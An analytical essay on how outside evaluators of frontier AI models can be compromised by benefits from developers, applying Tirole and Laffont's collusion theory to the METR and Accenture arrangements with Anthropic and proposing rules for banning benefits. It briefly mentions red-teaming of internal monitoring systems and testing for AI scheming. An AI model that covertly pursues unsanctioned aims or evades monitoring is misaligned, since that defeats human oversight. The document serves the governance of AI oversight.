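# Which benefits from AI developers to their testers a regulator can observe or ban

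## Who tests frontier AI models and what developers give them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Some of the models' abilities are dangerous. A model that writes good software may also find ways into other people's computers, and a model that knows a great deal of biology may help someone make a pathogen. Models also work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and may do things that nobody asked for. The companies test for all of this themselves, but a bad result can delay a valuable product, so governments and the public have reason to want outside testing as well. A small group of organisations now does this.

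The developer is the company that builds the model and wants to release it. The tester, more often called an "evaluator" in the field, is the outside organisation or person who examines the model, or the developer's safety practices, and reports on them. The regulator is the public authority, or the public acting through one, that relies on the report and sets the rules.

Testers of AI models stand in the same position towards developers as auditors do towards the companies whose accounts they check, and as credit rating agencies do towards bond issuers. The inspected party may offer something the inspector wants in exchange for a softer report, which economists call collusion. Collusion is hard to police, partly because much of what passes between an inspector and a company has a legitimate purpose.

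### Testing before release and testing from inside

In a pre-release evaluation, the developer gives the tester access to a finished or nearly finished model shortly before launch. The tester sets the model tasks, studies what it does, and reports the extent of its dangerous abilities. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, lists two such evaluations from 2026 in *Updates*, its list of publications, one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and one of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR pointed out in January 2025 that developers use new models internally before selling them, so a model can do harm before these evaluations take place.

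Embedded evaluation is an attempt to close that gap. The tester's staff work inside the developer, with access close to that of an employee. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, question employees directly, and check whether the company keeps its safety promises. The first stays were short. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, with results published in March 2026. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later did the same at OpenAI.

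Standing access dates from September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay that every frontier company give a team of outside testers continuing, employee-like access. He committed Anthropic to doing so whatever other companies did, and cited the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR that OpenAI is also expanding its work with outside testers.

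Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluations directly, but said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments. Neither source of funding exists yet. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

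METR followed on 15 October, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also set out its criteria for independence, including that a tester should hold no equity in the company it evaluates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms in more detail. Six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories of sensitive information fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

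### Who the testers are and who invites them

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the tester that appears most often in the public record. It has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research, founded in London, looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its users did not give it. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, builds tools for examining how models behave, and SecureBio concentrates on biological risks. Governments also have testing bodies, the best known of which is Britain's AI Security Institute. Among commercial firms, Accenture works for Anthropic through Faculty, its specialist AI business, and the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was in early talks with Anthropic in October.

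A developer can take a tester's findings into account when deciding whether to release a model and with what safeguards. METR names the public, governments and companies as its readers, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. Legislators also consult testers. In September 2026 METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on incidents involving AI agents, and a House committee met representatives of METR, Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic about similar incidents.

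Still, in most cases the developer invites the tester, rather than a regulator appointing one. The American process is voluntary. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) described a race in September to become the approved outside evaluator. The White House was inclined to let the industry find ways to police itself, but some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing testing groups were too close to the leading companies.

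The banking comparison fails here because a bank cannot remove its supervisor, who works for a public authority, while an AI company can remove a tester working inside it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, partly because it has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Gyges also calls the whole proposal suspicious, which the evidence does not support, since a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny had easier ways to do it. But the point about revocation is right, and Anthropic seems to accept part of it, since it has set a target date of 15 December 2026 for a proposal on how governments could support embedded testers' funding, access and independence.

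No one has settled what an embedded tester may see or must report, as Anthropic said when it announced the Accenture partnership. The closest existing standard is AEF-1, in which the AI Evaluator Forum sets minimum operating conditions for independent outside evaluations.

### METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, along with the terms of the engagement. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, starting two months before Anthropic announced the standing arrangement and overlapping with it for the last two weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people.

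They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on headcount, staff use of AI, computing power used for training, and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR called the access unprecedented in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), which also lists forecasts for a future model. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also shared the private version of its August Risk Report. The public version sets out the dangers the company sees in its models.

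METR's access had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR never tried the unreleased models, though it had not asked to. Midway through, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, before METR had reached a conclusion. Readers know about the withdrawal only because METR disclosed it.

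Anthropic paid METR nothing for the work. Donations fund METR, which says it has never accepted money from AI companies and turns down gifts made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It can afford to refuse this money because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic did give METR free tokens, the units in which developers measure model use, and METR used most of them to analyse data. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period.

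METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published text, a broader right than the fixed categories in the October terms. METR could say whether Anthropic had used that right, and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A table shows which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. The items it could not describe publicly included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

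Readers of the assessment know roughly what kind of evidence is missing but cannot check it. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Anthropic's reason for redacting is plausible, since a rival would find such figures useful. But the same right to redact would also cover a developer that wanted to avoid embarrassment, and only the tester could tell the difference. METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

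METR had been blunter about this pressure earlier in the year. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. In a note on method in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR says that its work depends on good working relationships with companies, and that this affected the pilot's design, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions such as how hard to push back on redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. No payment was involved, but by METR's own account the value it placed on these relationships affected its work.

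This did not stop METR from criticizing Anthropic. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report, and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR found that a staff survey Anthropic relied on gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. Three months later METR staff were working inside Anthropic with deeper access than before, though one case cannot establish that criticizing a developer is always safe.

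### What can pass from a developer to a tester

The METR engagement involved no fee, but it gave the tester access, free tokens and, for one person, a job offer. The benefits vary between engagements. Listing a benefit does not imply that it is a bribe. Testers need access to a model to test it, commercial testers have to earn a living, and researchers who change employers have usually just found a better job. A regulator still needs the list because a developer could in principle make any benefit on it depend on what the tester reports.

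- A developer can pay a fee for the test, and can then choose whether to hire the same tester for the next one.
- It can give one tester early or unusually deep access to its models, data and staff, refuse the same to another, and take it away later.
- It can offer jobs to the people who test its models.
- Research grants, free use of its models and free computing time let a tester do work that it would otherwise have to pay for or give up.
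- Testers, members of their families or the donors who support them may own shares in the developer, and would then lose money if a bad report lowered the company's value.
- Joint papers, a mention in the documents that accompany a new model and the standing that comes with an invitation can all help a tester to recruit staff and raise funds, and people who work side by side often become friends.

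## How a hidden payment spoils an inspector's report

The benefits on this list do harm when they depend on what the tester reports. A side benefit is anything of value that the tester gets from the developer apart from the reward the regulator has set or approved. A side contract is an agreement to trade a side benefit for a milder report. It can be unspoken, so long as both parties understand that a harsh report would end a benefit that a mild one would continue.

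The economic theory of such deals goes back to Jean Tirole. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), he asked why people at the top of an organisation find it so hard to learn the truth from the middle ranks. He argued that people in the middle often have more to gain by siding with those they watch than with those they report to.

### Three levels and two kinds of reward

Tirole's organisations have three levels. The principal wants work done but cannot watch it, and the agent does the work. The supervisor, in the middle, does none of the work and reports to the principal on what the agent is doing. His examples include a manager, a foreman and a worker, and a government, its defence department and a defence contractor. In AI testing, the regulator is the principal, the tester is the supervisor and the developer is the agent.

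A supervisor can report something other than what they saw, because the principal has only the report to go on. Whether the supervisor does so depends on who rewards them and for what.

Tirole divides rewards into overt and covert ones. Overt rewards depend only on the outcome of the work and the supervisor's report, which all three parties know, and each party knows the other contracts when signing its own. The principal can therefore take every overt reward into account when setting pay. All other rewards are covert, and Tirole calls the payments they involve hidden transfers.

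Tirole's definition of a hidden transfer covers secret payments, but also payments that the principal can see and cannot use in court as evidence of a deal. For example, defence contractors openly hire civil servants they have dealt with. The contractor can always say that it hired the official for his talent, and sometimes that will be true. So a regulator may see a benefit but be unable to prove that it was given in return for anything.

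Most hidden transfers are not money, because cash is hard to disguise. If a doctoral student gave his adviser cash, no one would believe an innocent explanation. But Tirole notes that in some countries students customarily do research or write papers for their advisers, and nobody could show that any particular paper was written in exchange for a good reference.

### When every reward is in the open

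In Tirole's main example, a factory worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. The owner has to pay on delivery, before finding out which ones are faulty, so he hires an engineer to take a sample, count the faulty pieces and report the number. The engineer can understate the count. If he finds five faulty pieces, he can show the owner only two. He cannot overstate the count, because the worker could challenge him to produce the extra ones.

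If all rewards are overt, the owner can solve his problem by paying the engineer a fixed wage regardless of the report. The engineer then has nothing to gain by lying, and the owner can cut the worker's pay for each faulty piece just as if he had drawn the sample himself. Tirole assumes that the engineer dislikes risk, and since a fixed wage carries none, the owner need pay no more than the engineer could earn elsewhere.

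An engineer on a fixed wage has nothing to gain by telling the truth either. In his appendix, Tirole deals with this by having the owner add a tiny payment for each faulty piece the engineer reports. The payment is enough to make the engineer report truthfully, and it does not tempt him to exaggerate because he cannot invent faults.

METR's funding from donations looks much like a fixed wage, since no developer pays it more or less depending on what it finds. By Tirole's reasoning, that is enough for an honest report if METR and a developer exchange nothing else of value. But METR also values its relationships with companies, and it acknowledged that they affected its pilot assessment.

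### When the worker can pay the engineer

Now suppose the worker can reward the engineer and the owner cannot stop it. The owner cuts the worker's pay by 10 for each faulty piece, and the engineer finds five, so an honest report costs the worker 50. If the worker pays the engineer 20 to report no faults, the worker gains 30 and the engineer gains 20. Both gain from any payment between 0 and 50, and a fixed wage gives the engineer no reason to refuse.

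A hidden payment leads to one false report and also makes the worker less careful with the next batch, because he knows beforehand that he can bribe the inspector for less than the penalty.

Paying the engineer well for reporting faults also fails in this example. If the owner pays him more for reporting five faulty pieces than the worker loses by them, the two have no reason to hide the faults, but the worker can gain by making bad pieces on purpose and sharing the engineer's reward. Tirole's proof covers any pay scale the owner might choose. Because the engineer can always report fewer faults than he found, worse work never lowers the pair's joint income, so the worker has no reason to take care.

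When rewards are overt, the owner can learn everything the engineer knows by paying only his wage. With hidden transfers, he can't get useful information at any price and would do better not to hire an engineer at all, even though the engineer is just as skilled and his sample just as good.

Tirole thought that supervisors can sometimes be useful. In the factory, the owner sees only the delivery. If he could also see a later outcome that depends on quality, such as customers returning broken pieces, he could tie the engineer's pay to it. The engineer would then have his own reason to press the worker for good work. In the extreme case, where the outcome is money and the engineer does not mind risk, the engineer can take on all the gains and losses while the owner draws a fixed income. Tirole thought this was rare, since most supervisors do mind risk.

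AI testing has later outcomes of this kind too. After release, people may find that a model has an ability that the tester played down, or the model may be involved in an accident or an attack. But serious incidents may come long after the test, and they can have causes that no tester could have caught. No nonprofit with a few dozen staff could bear the losses from a major incident. Later outcomes can therefore supplement a tester's other incentives but are too weak to replace them.

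Side contracts also have an advantage over the principal's own dealings with the supervisor, because the agent usually knows what the supervisor saw and can tell whether the supervisor kept the bargain. The principal may need a very long relationship with the supervisor to learn the same thing. The same advantage exists in AI testing. A developer that reviews a report before publication, as Anthropic did with METR's in the autumn of 2026, knows what the tester left out, while the public does not.

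### Evidence that a tester can hide but not forge

The factory example is harsh partly because hidden transfers in it are as good as cash. Tirole's later work with Jean-Jacques Laffont made them worth less than cash. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988, journal version 1991) studies a regulated firm, the agency that watches it, and the US Congress. The firm's costs may be high or low, and a low-cost firm makes more money if Congress doesn't know its costs are low. The agency sometimes finds proof of the firm's costs and otherwise finds nothing. It can hide proof by claiming it found nothing, but it cannot make proof up.

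When the proof shows low costs, the firm can try to buy the agency's silence, but a benefit worth one dollar to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, where λ > 0 is the transfer cost. Laffont and Tirole give several reasons for this loss. A cash bribe exposes both parties to legal sanctions. Officials would rather have money than the dinners and outings that firms can safely offer. Favouring a particular interest may also offend an official's sense of public duty. Tirole (1992), in *Collusion and the Theory of Organizations*, likewise assumed that transfers lose some of their value.

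The same reasoning gives a condition for honesty in AI testing. Suppose a tester has found evidence of a dangerous ability, such as a full record of the AI model breaking into a computer network. The tester can leave the record out of its report but cannot fake one. Four quantities matter:

- D is the stake, meaning what the developer gains if the finding stays hidden.
- k is the share of each unit the developer spends that reaches the tester as a benefit. In Laffont and Tirole's terms it equals 1/(1 + λ).
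- s is the reward that the tester gets for reporting an adverse finding, over and above its pay for a clean report.
- f is the expected penalty for hiding one, meaning the chance of getting caught multiplied by the sanction.

The developer will spend up to D to keep the finding quiet. If it spends all of D, the tester receives kD. By hiding the finding, the tester gives up s and expects to lose f. So hiding pays when

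kD > s + f

and the tester reports honestly when s + f is at least as large as kD. If hiding pays, the developer need not spend the whole stake. Anything above (s + f)/k will do, and the two parties can bargain over the rest. Without the penalty, this is the condition that Laffont and Tirole derive for their agency.

Suppose the stake is 100, one test in five turns up an adverse finding, and hiding one carries no penalty. If the developer has a channel almost as good as cash, with k at 0.9, the regulator must pay 90 for each adverse finding, an average of 18 per test. If the only channel is inefficient, with k at 0.2, the developer has to spend five units for every one the tester receives, and a reward of 20 is enough, an average of 4 per test.

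If an adverse finding would delay a product and cost the developer $100 million, even at k = 0.2 the tester would have to lose $20 million by hiding the finding. That is more than a quarter of the commitments METR raised in the six months to August 2026.

The calculation assumes the tester cares only about its income, as Tirole's supervisor does. Real testers also care about the truth and their reputations, and many people go into this work because they worry about AI. An honest tester may refuse an offer that it would accept under the formula. The condition is still useful because a regulator cannot measure how scrupulous a tester is and needs rules that also work for less scrupulous ones.

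When a supervisor can hide evidence but not forge it, a principal should trust some reports more than others. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee 2009), a survey of this literature, describes a version of Tirole's theory in which the supervisor may find proof that helps the agent, proof that hurts him, or nothing. A supervisor who colludes with the agent will still hand over the helpful proof, since both want the principal to see it. The principal should be suspicious when the supervisor claims to have found nothing. Most reassuring results in AI testing are of this kind. The tester reports trying and failing to get the AI model to do something dangerous, and a reader cannot tell whether the attempt really failed or succeeded and went unreported.

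Laffont and Tirole also conclude that an interest group can influence the agency only when the group wants Congress not to see the evidence, because the agency can hide evidence but not invent it. By the same logic, a campaign against a developer could not buy a false alarm from a tester that had to produce real evidence.

That protection disappears when the report is a matter of judgement. METR judged that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, but someone else might have judged the same evidence differently. If a regulator paid a bonus for every unfavourable judgement, testers would have a reason to be unfavourable. A reward for adverse findings therefore works much better for records of what an AI model did than for opinions about whether a company's precautions are good enough.

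A tester can also favor a developer without hiding anything. Tirole treats the supervisor's information as given, but a tester decides which tests to run and how hard to try, so one who would rather not find a problem can skip the test that might reveal it. A penalty for concealing evidence doesn't prevent this, because there is no evidence to conceal. A reward for adverse findings does help, because it gives the tester a reason to look.

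Tirole also considers a supervisor who commits to a level of supervision before the agent acts. If this supervisor reports the agent's mistake, he also admits that his supervision was inadequate. Tirole gives the example of a colonel answering for his regiment. Similarly, an embedded tester who watched an AI model throughout its training and raised no objection may be reluctant to report later that something went wrong, even if the developer has given the tester no benefit.

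### What a regulator can change

A regulator can try to change each of the condition's four terms. The table shows the reward needed in four cases, assuming an adverse finding in one test out of five.

| Stake (D) | Share reaching the tester (k) | Expected penalty (f) | Reward needed per adverse finding (s) | Average reward per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0 | 90 | 18 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
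| 100 | 0.9 | 30 | 60 | 12 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 0 | 45 | 9 |

Raising the reward for an adverse finding is the most direct approach, and it can cost less than it seems because the regulator can lower the basic fee at the same time. If a tester would normally accept 50 per test, the regulator can pay 32 for a clean result and 122 for an adverse one. The average is still 50, and the gap of 90 is enough to outweigh an offer made through the cash-like channel. But the tester's income then varies a lot from test to test, which a small organisation with salaries to pay may not accept. The regulator also cannot cut the basic fee below zero. A tester funded entirely by donations or a flat fee earns no reward for an adverse finding. If it faces no penalty either, any benefit from the developer makes hiding the finding worthwhile.

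The penalty in the third row of the table could be a one-in-ten chance of losing 300. The chance of punishment limits this approach more than the size of the fine does. Tirole defines a hidden transfer as one that the principal cannot use as proof of a deal, so a regulator will rarely be able to penalize anyone for taking a bribe. Concealing evidence is easier to prove than taking a bribe to conceal it. A regulator could require testers to keep a complete log of every test and punish them for gaps between the log and the report, without having to show that the developer gave them anything.

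Laffont and Tirole mainly emphasize reducing the firm's stake. In their theory, Congress responds to the danger of collusion by giving the firm weaker incentives to cut its costs. A firm with low costs then has less profit to protect and less reason to pay for silence, but some firms work less hard at cutting costs. Regulators of AI would face the same trade-off. If an adverse finding led to extra safeguards instead of a blocked release, a developer would have less reason to suppress it, but also less reason to avoid it by building a safer AI model.

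A second tester can lower the stake without weakening the consequences. If there is an even chance that the second tester will find and report the same problem, hiding it is worth half as much to the developer, and the reward needed falls from 90 to 45 (last row of the table). The two testers have to be independent, because a developer that can buy one report through an easy channel may be able to buy both.

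The last term is the channel. A regulator can ban the benefits that transfer most easily and so force a developer to use ones that transfer less easily. This moves the example from the first row to the second. To enforce the ban, the regulator has to see the benefit but does not have to prove what it was for. The ban achieves little if an equally good channel stays open.

The general method is to design rewards so that no side contract is worth making. Laffont and Tirole show that the principal loses nothing by using only such schemes when the evidence can be verified, but may do better to tolerate some side payments when nobody can prove what they know. Because a well-designed scheme prevents bribes, their absence does not show that the danger was imaginary.

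### Where transfer costs come from

So far k has been an assumed number. Laffont himself came to see this as a weakness, and he worked with Antoine Faure-Grimaud and David Martimort on deriving the cost of a side contract from the circumstances of the people who make it.

One approach starts from the supervisor's dislike of risk. A reward for adverse findings makes income uncertain, so a risk-averse supervisor will want extra pay to accept it. In a 1998 discussion paper, *A Theory of Supervision with Endogenous Transaction Costs*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort found that the best contract for such a supervisor is the same as in a simpler theory with hard evidence and an assumed transfer cost. The assumed cost can therefore stand in for the supervisor's attitude to risk. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) continues this work, with a cost that also depends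 on the size of the stake.

For small risks, the extra pay that a person needs for accepting an uncertain income grows roughly in proportion to the variance of that income. If a reward arrives one time in five, its variance grows with the square of its size, so a reward of 90 calls for about four times as much compensation for risk as one of 45, and about twenty times as much as one of 20. A smaller reward therefore saves a regulator money on both the reward and the compensation for risk, which shrinks faster. The same reward will also usually cost more to offer to a small nonprofit than to a large consulting firm, which can spread the risk over many contracts.

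This work explains why a regulator may have to pay a lot for an honest report, but not why a particular job offer or block of free computing time is worth less to the tester than it costs the developer. Laffont and Tirole's list of legal risk, awkward gifts and professional conscience still explains that better, and a regulator would have to estimate k separately for each kind of benefit.

The two parties may also know too little about each other to strike a deal. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) models a supervisor who cannot prove anything he reports and has only a rough idea of the agent's production costs, which only the agent knows exactly. When the supervisor proposes a side contract, he therefore has to guess how much a false report is worth to the agent.

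Suppose a tester thinks that a softer report is worth either 100 or 40 to the developer, with equal probability. If the tester asks for 40, the developer always agrees. If it asks for 100, the developer agrees half the time, so the tester receives 50 on average. A tester who wants the most money therefore asks for 100. When the report is worth only 40 to the developer, the deal falls through and the regulator gets an honest report. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues show that because some deals fail this way, a report from the supervisor (here, the tester) is worth something to the principal (the regulator) even though the supervisor cannot prove what it says.

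They also find that a supervisor can know too much. His report is useless if he knows nothing about the agent's costs, but also if he knows them exactly, because he and the agent can then agree on every profitable lie and act as one. He is most valuable to the principal somewhere in between. An embedded tester learns far more about release plans and commercial pressures than one who receives a finished AI model for a few weeks, so can better judge what a mild report would be worth to the developer. This is a reason to prefer hard evidence from embedded testers over general assurances, but not a reason to keep them out, since their access also helps them find that evidence.

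I would not expect this friction to protect AI testing much, however.

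## Four questions to ask of any benefit

Some deals will fail because the tester misjudges what a softer report is worth, but a regulator cannot rely on this and has to address the benefits themselves. Can it learn that the tester received a given benefit? Can it prove this in court? Does the benefit depend on what the tester reports? Could the tester still do the test without it?

### Seeing, proving and linking

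Tirole's hidden transfers also include any reward that the other parties cannot make their own contracts depend on, even one that everyone can see. He groups these with secret payments because the principal can do equally little about either.

A regulator choosing a remedy has to take them apart again. It also has to split the matter of evidence in two. It may be unable to show that the tester received anything. Or it may have a signed contract that shows exactly what the tester received, and no evidence of what the developer got in return. That gives four properties:

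- A benefit is visible if the regulator can learn that the tester received it.
- It is provable if the regulator can show this to a court or licensing body with evidence they would accept.
- It is tied to the finding if the tester would have received more, less or nothing after reporting something else.
- It is separable if the developer can stop providing it and the tester can still do the test properly.

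If an official hears from a former employee that a developer paid for a tester's holiday, the official may still have no receipt or willing witness to prove it. A secret bank transfer is easy to prove once someone finds it, so disclosure rules can turn some hidden benefits into provable ones.

*Inducing Agents to Report Hidden Trades* (2010), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes one way to get people to disclose their deals. Traders in its model can promise the same asset to several buyers and then default. To learn about these contracts, a central body gets traders to report one another, caps each trader's position and publishes the names of those who reach the cap. A regulator could ask developers and testers for separate lists of benefits and compare them. I expect this would work less well in AI testing, because a buyer in the asset market loses money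 if the seller has made too many promises, whereas a developer and a tester with a deal would both prefer to leave it off their lists. Rival testers whom the developer turned down would have a better reason to report it.

A regulator will find it much harder to establish whether a benefit was tied to the finding, because the tester wrote only one report and the regulator cannot see what would have happened after a different one. A written deal would supply the missing evidence, so the parties have a good reason not to write one. Tirole points out that a contractor who finds five faulty pieces cannot report none to the principal and then sign a side contract based on five, if the principal may later see that contract. Likewise, a written deal to leave a finding out of a safety report would have to mention the finding. The parties do better to leave the deal unspoken and rely on repeated dealings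 to keep each other to it. Tirole thought that in short relationships, a sense of honour, social custom or reluctance to hurt someone face to face could also make people keep such a deal.

A regulator could have a complete list of the benefits a developer gave a tester and still not know whether any of them led the tester to soften its report.

I count a benefit as tied to the finding if it depends on which tests the tester runs or on what the tester writes about them. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish a deal to misreport what the supervisor found from an earlier deal in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking. A tester who has agreed to skip a test has no result to hide. In their model, the principal prevents the earlier deal by widening the gap between the pay for an empty report and the pay for one with evidence.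 The principal can ignore the risk of that deal if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost, but searching an AI model for rare dangerous behaviour does not fit that condition well.

### When to forbid dealings

Tests require some dealings between developers and testers, so a regulator can't avoid these difficulties by banning all such dealings. It needs a way to tell useful dealings from harmful ones.

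*Regulating trade among agents* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1990) studies when a principal should stop its agents from making private arrangements with one another. *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations* (Itoh, 1991) sets out the result for two workers whose outputs each depend partly on effort and partly on luck, where the employer sees only the outputs. If the same luck affects both, as with two salespeople working in one town, the employer learns a lot by comparing them and can pay each for outselling the other. A private agreement to take it easy together would ruin this comparison, so the employer should forbid it.

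If their luck is unrelated, the comparison is useless and private arrangements can help, provided the workers can watch each other's effort. Suppose a worker must earn 40 cents on each extra dollar of output to work hard enough. If two equally cautious workers split that 40 cents and decide together how hard to work, they still earn 40 cents between them, but each bears only half the risk. The cost of bearing risk grows with the square of a person's share, so the total cost falls by half (0.2² twice is 0.08, against 0.4² = 0.16), and the employer can pay them less. Holmström and Milgrom find that the employer gains from private dealings when the outputs share less luck than a certain amount, and loses when they share more. Itoh adds that the employer never gains if the workers can see only what the employer sees.

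A tester produces information about the developer, unlike a worker producing alongside another. Itoh repeats Tirole's conclusion that when one party supplies information about another, the principal would forbid side dealings between them if it could. The point about information still applies, because only dealings that give the tester knowledge the regulator lacks can help the regulator. Examples are use of the model, internal data or answers from staff. The tester learns nothing about the model from owning shares in the developer, so the regulator loses nothing by forbidding them.

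How much the regulator gains by forbidding side benefits depends partly on how the tester is paid. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2018) considers an employee who works at home, where he can also watch television or pursue other projects. If he earned the full value of his output, he would lose income for every hour he took off, and his employer would not need to restrict him. The lower his commission, the more time he spends on private activities, and the more the employer gains by ruling them out. A tester funded by donations or a flat fee earns no commission on adverse findings, so it needs tighter limits on side benefits than one with a large reward for reporting them. But Holmström also notes that permission to pursue private activities is a form of pay. A tester that has to give up consulting income or job prospects will want something in return, and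 the regulator or a donor will have to provide it.

### Four hard cases

Anthropic's fees to Accenture are highly visible because Anthropic announced them, and invoices would prove them. A fee is not tied to the finding if both sides fix it before the test and the developer pays it in full whatever the result. The next fee may be tied to it, but an invoice for a second engagement looks the same whether the tester won the work with good testing or a lenient report. Whether a fee is separable depends on who else could pay for the testing. The pooled fund that Anthropic wants does not exist yet, so banning developers' fees tomorrow would stop much commercial testing. With a fund in place, the same ban would do little harm. A regulator can therefore make a benefit separable by first setting up an alternative.

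Suppose a tester writes a harsh report in spring, and in autumn the developer hires someone else. The benefit was a contract that the tester expected and did not get, so there is no payment to record or ban. A regulator would notice the loss only if it knew that the contract had been likely, and the developer could say that its budget had shrunk or that the new model needed a specialist in biology. Contracts that developers do award are just as hard to interpret. Tirole cites the economist F. M. Scherer's study of American weapons buying, which found many companies that won a very desirable new programme after doing plainly unsatisfactory work.

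A pattern across many cases can sometimes be evidence when a single case is not. If a developer rehired nine out of ten testers after mild reports and two out of ten after harsh ones, a court might accept the difference as evidence. But frontier models have too few testers, and each has tested too few models for any one developer, to produce such figures.

A job offered a year after the test poses a different problem, because the reward comes after everyone has signed everything else. Tirole treats such a reward as hidden, even if the principal foresaw it, since no earlier contract could depend on it. Payroll records can prove that the tester got the job, but the report was influenced by the hope of a job, which left no record. Testers can form that hope without any promise if they notice that people who write mild reports tend to get hired.

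A late reward is also risky for the tester, who has already handed over the mild report and cannot force the developer to deliver. The tester can rely only on the developer's wish to be trusted by the next tester or on its staff's sense of honour, so the hope of a job is worth less than the job itself. A regulator cannot ban that hope, but it can ban the developer from hiring the tester for a fixed period, because employment can be proved and the test does not require it.

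The last case leaves the least evidence. A tester believes it will lose access to a developer's models if its next report causes trouble, so it softens the report and keeps its access. A regulator that checked whether the tester's benefits had changed with its findings would see no change, even though a harsher report would have ended the access. Comparing harsh and mild reports would not help either, because there would be no harsh ones. A tester can also face this pressure without being threatened. METR, for example, noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

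Threats can also come from the tester. Cont notes in *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information* that a supervisor might demand a payment by threatening to hide evidence that favours the agent, although he rules this out in his main model. A tester with a clean result could make the same threat to a developer waiting to release a product.

### A rule for sorting benefits

These cases suggest a rule:

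- If a benefit is provable and separable, ban it.
- If it is provable but the test needs it, fix it in advance, keep it the same whatever the tester finds, and have someone other than the developer decide on it.
- If it is not provable, a ban cannot stop the promise. Change who may be a tester, who chooses the tester, or how much depends on one tester's word.

The rule does not depend on whether the benefit was tied to the finding, because a regulator will almost never be able to prove that it was. A more practical test is whether the developer could still change the benefit after learning the result. A developer can reward a mild report with a fee it has yet to pay, but not with one it paid in full before the test.

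A ban should apply whatever the developer's reason for providing the benefit. Tirole argued that organisations run on impersonal rules partly because such rules leave no discretion to the people applying them, which makes it relatively easy to check that they have done so. A regulator enforcing a flat ban needs to show only that a person tested the developer's model and then received the benefit. It does not have to judge the developer's explanation, which may be honest. Anthropic's requirement that a tester hold no equity in the company it evaluates takes this form. But a flat ban also stops innocent benefits, such as hiring a tester purely because she is the best person for the job.

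A benefit that the test needs is harder to regulate. If the regulator fixes how much access a tester gets but lets the developer decide who gets it, the developer can still reward a mild report by inviting the tester back. If an outside body decides but can change the terms after seeing a draft report, the developer will lobby that body. The terms have to be fixed in advance for the next test as well as the current one, for example by granting three years of access that the developer cannot cut short because of a finding.

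When a regulator cannot prove a benefit, it can choose testers to whom a developer's promise is worth little. Tirole's example is France's *grands corps*, elite bodies of civil servants whose secure jobs and frequent moves kept them fairly independent of the organisations they worked with. He thought consulting firms had a similar advantage, because their staff spend only a short time with each client. That argument is weaker for Accenture, because its wider business with Anthropic can outlast any single evaluation.

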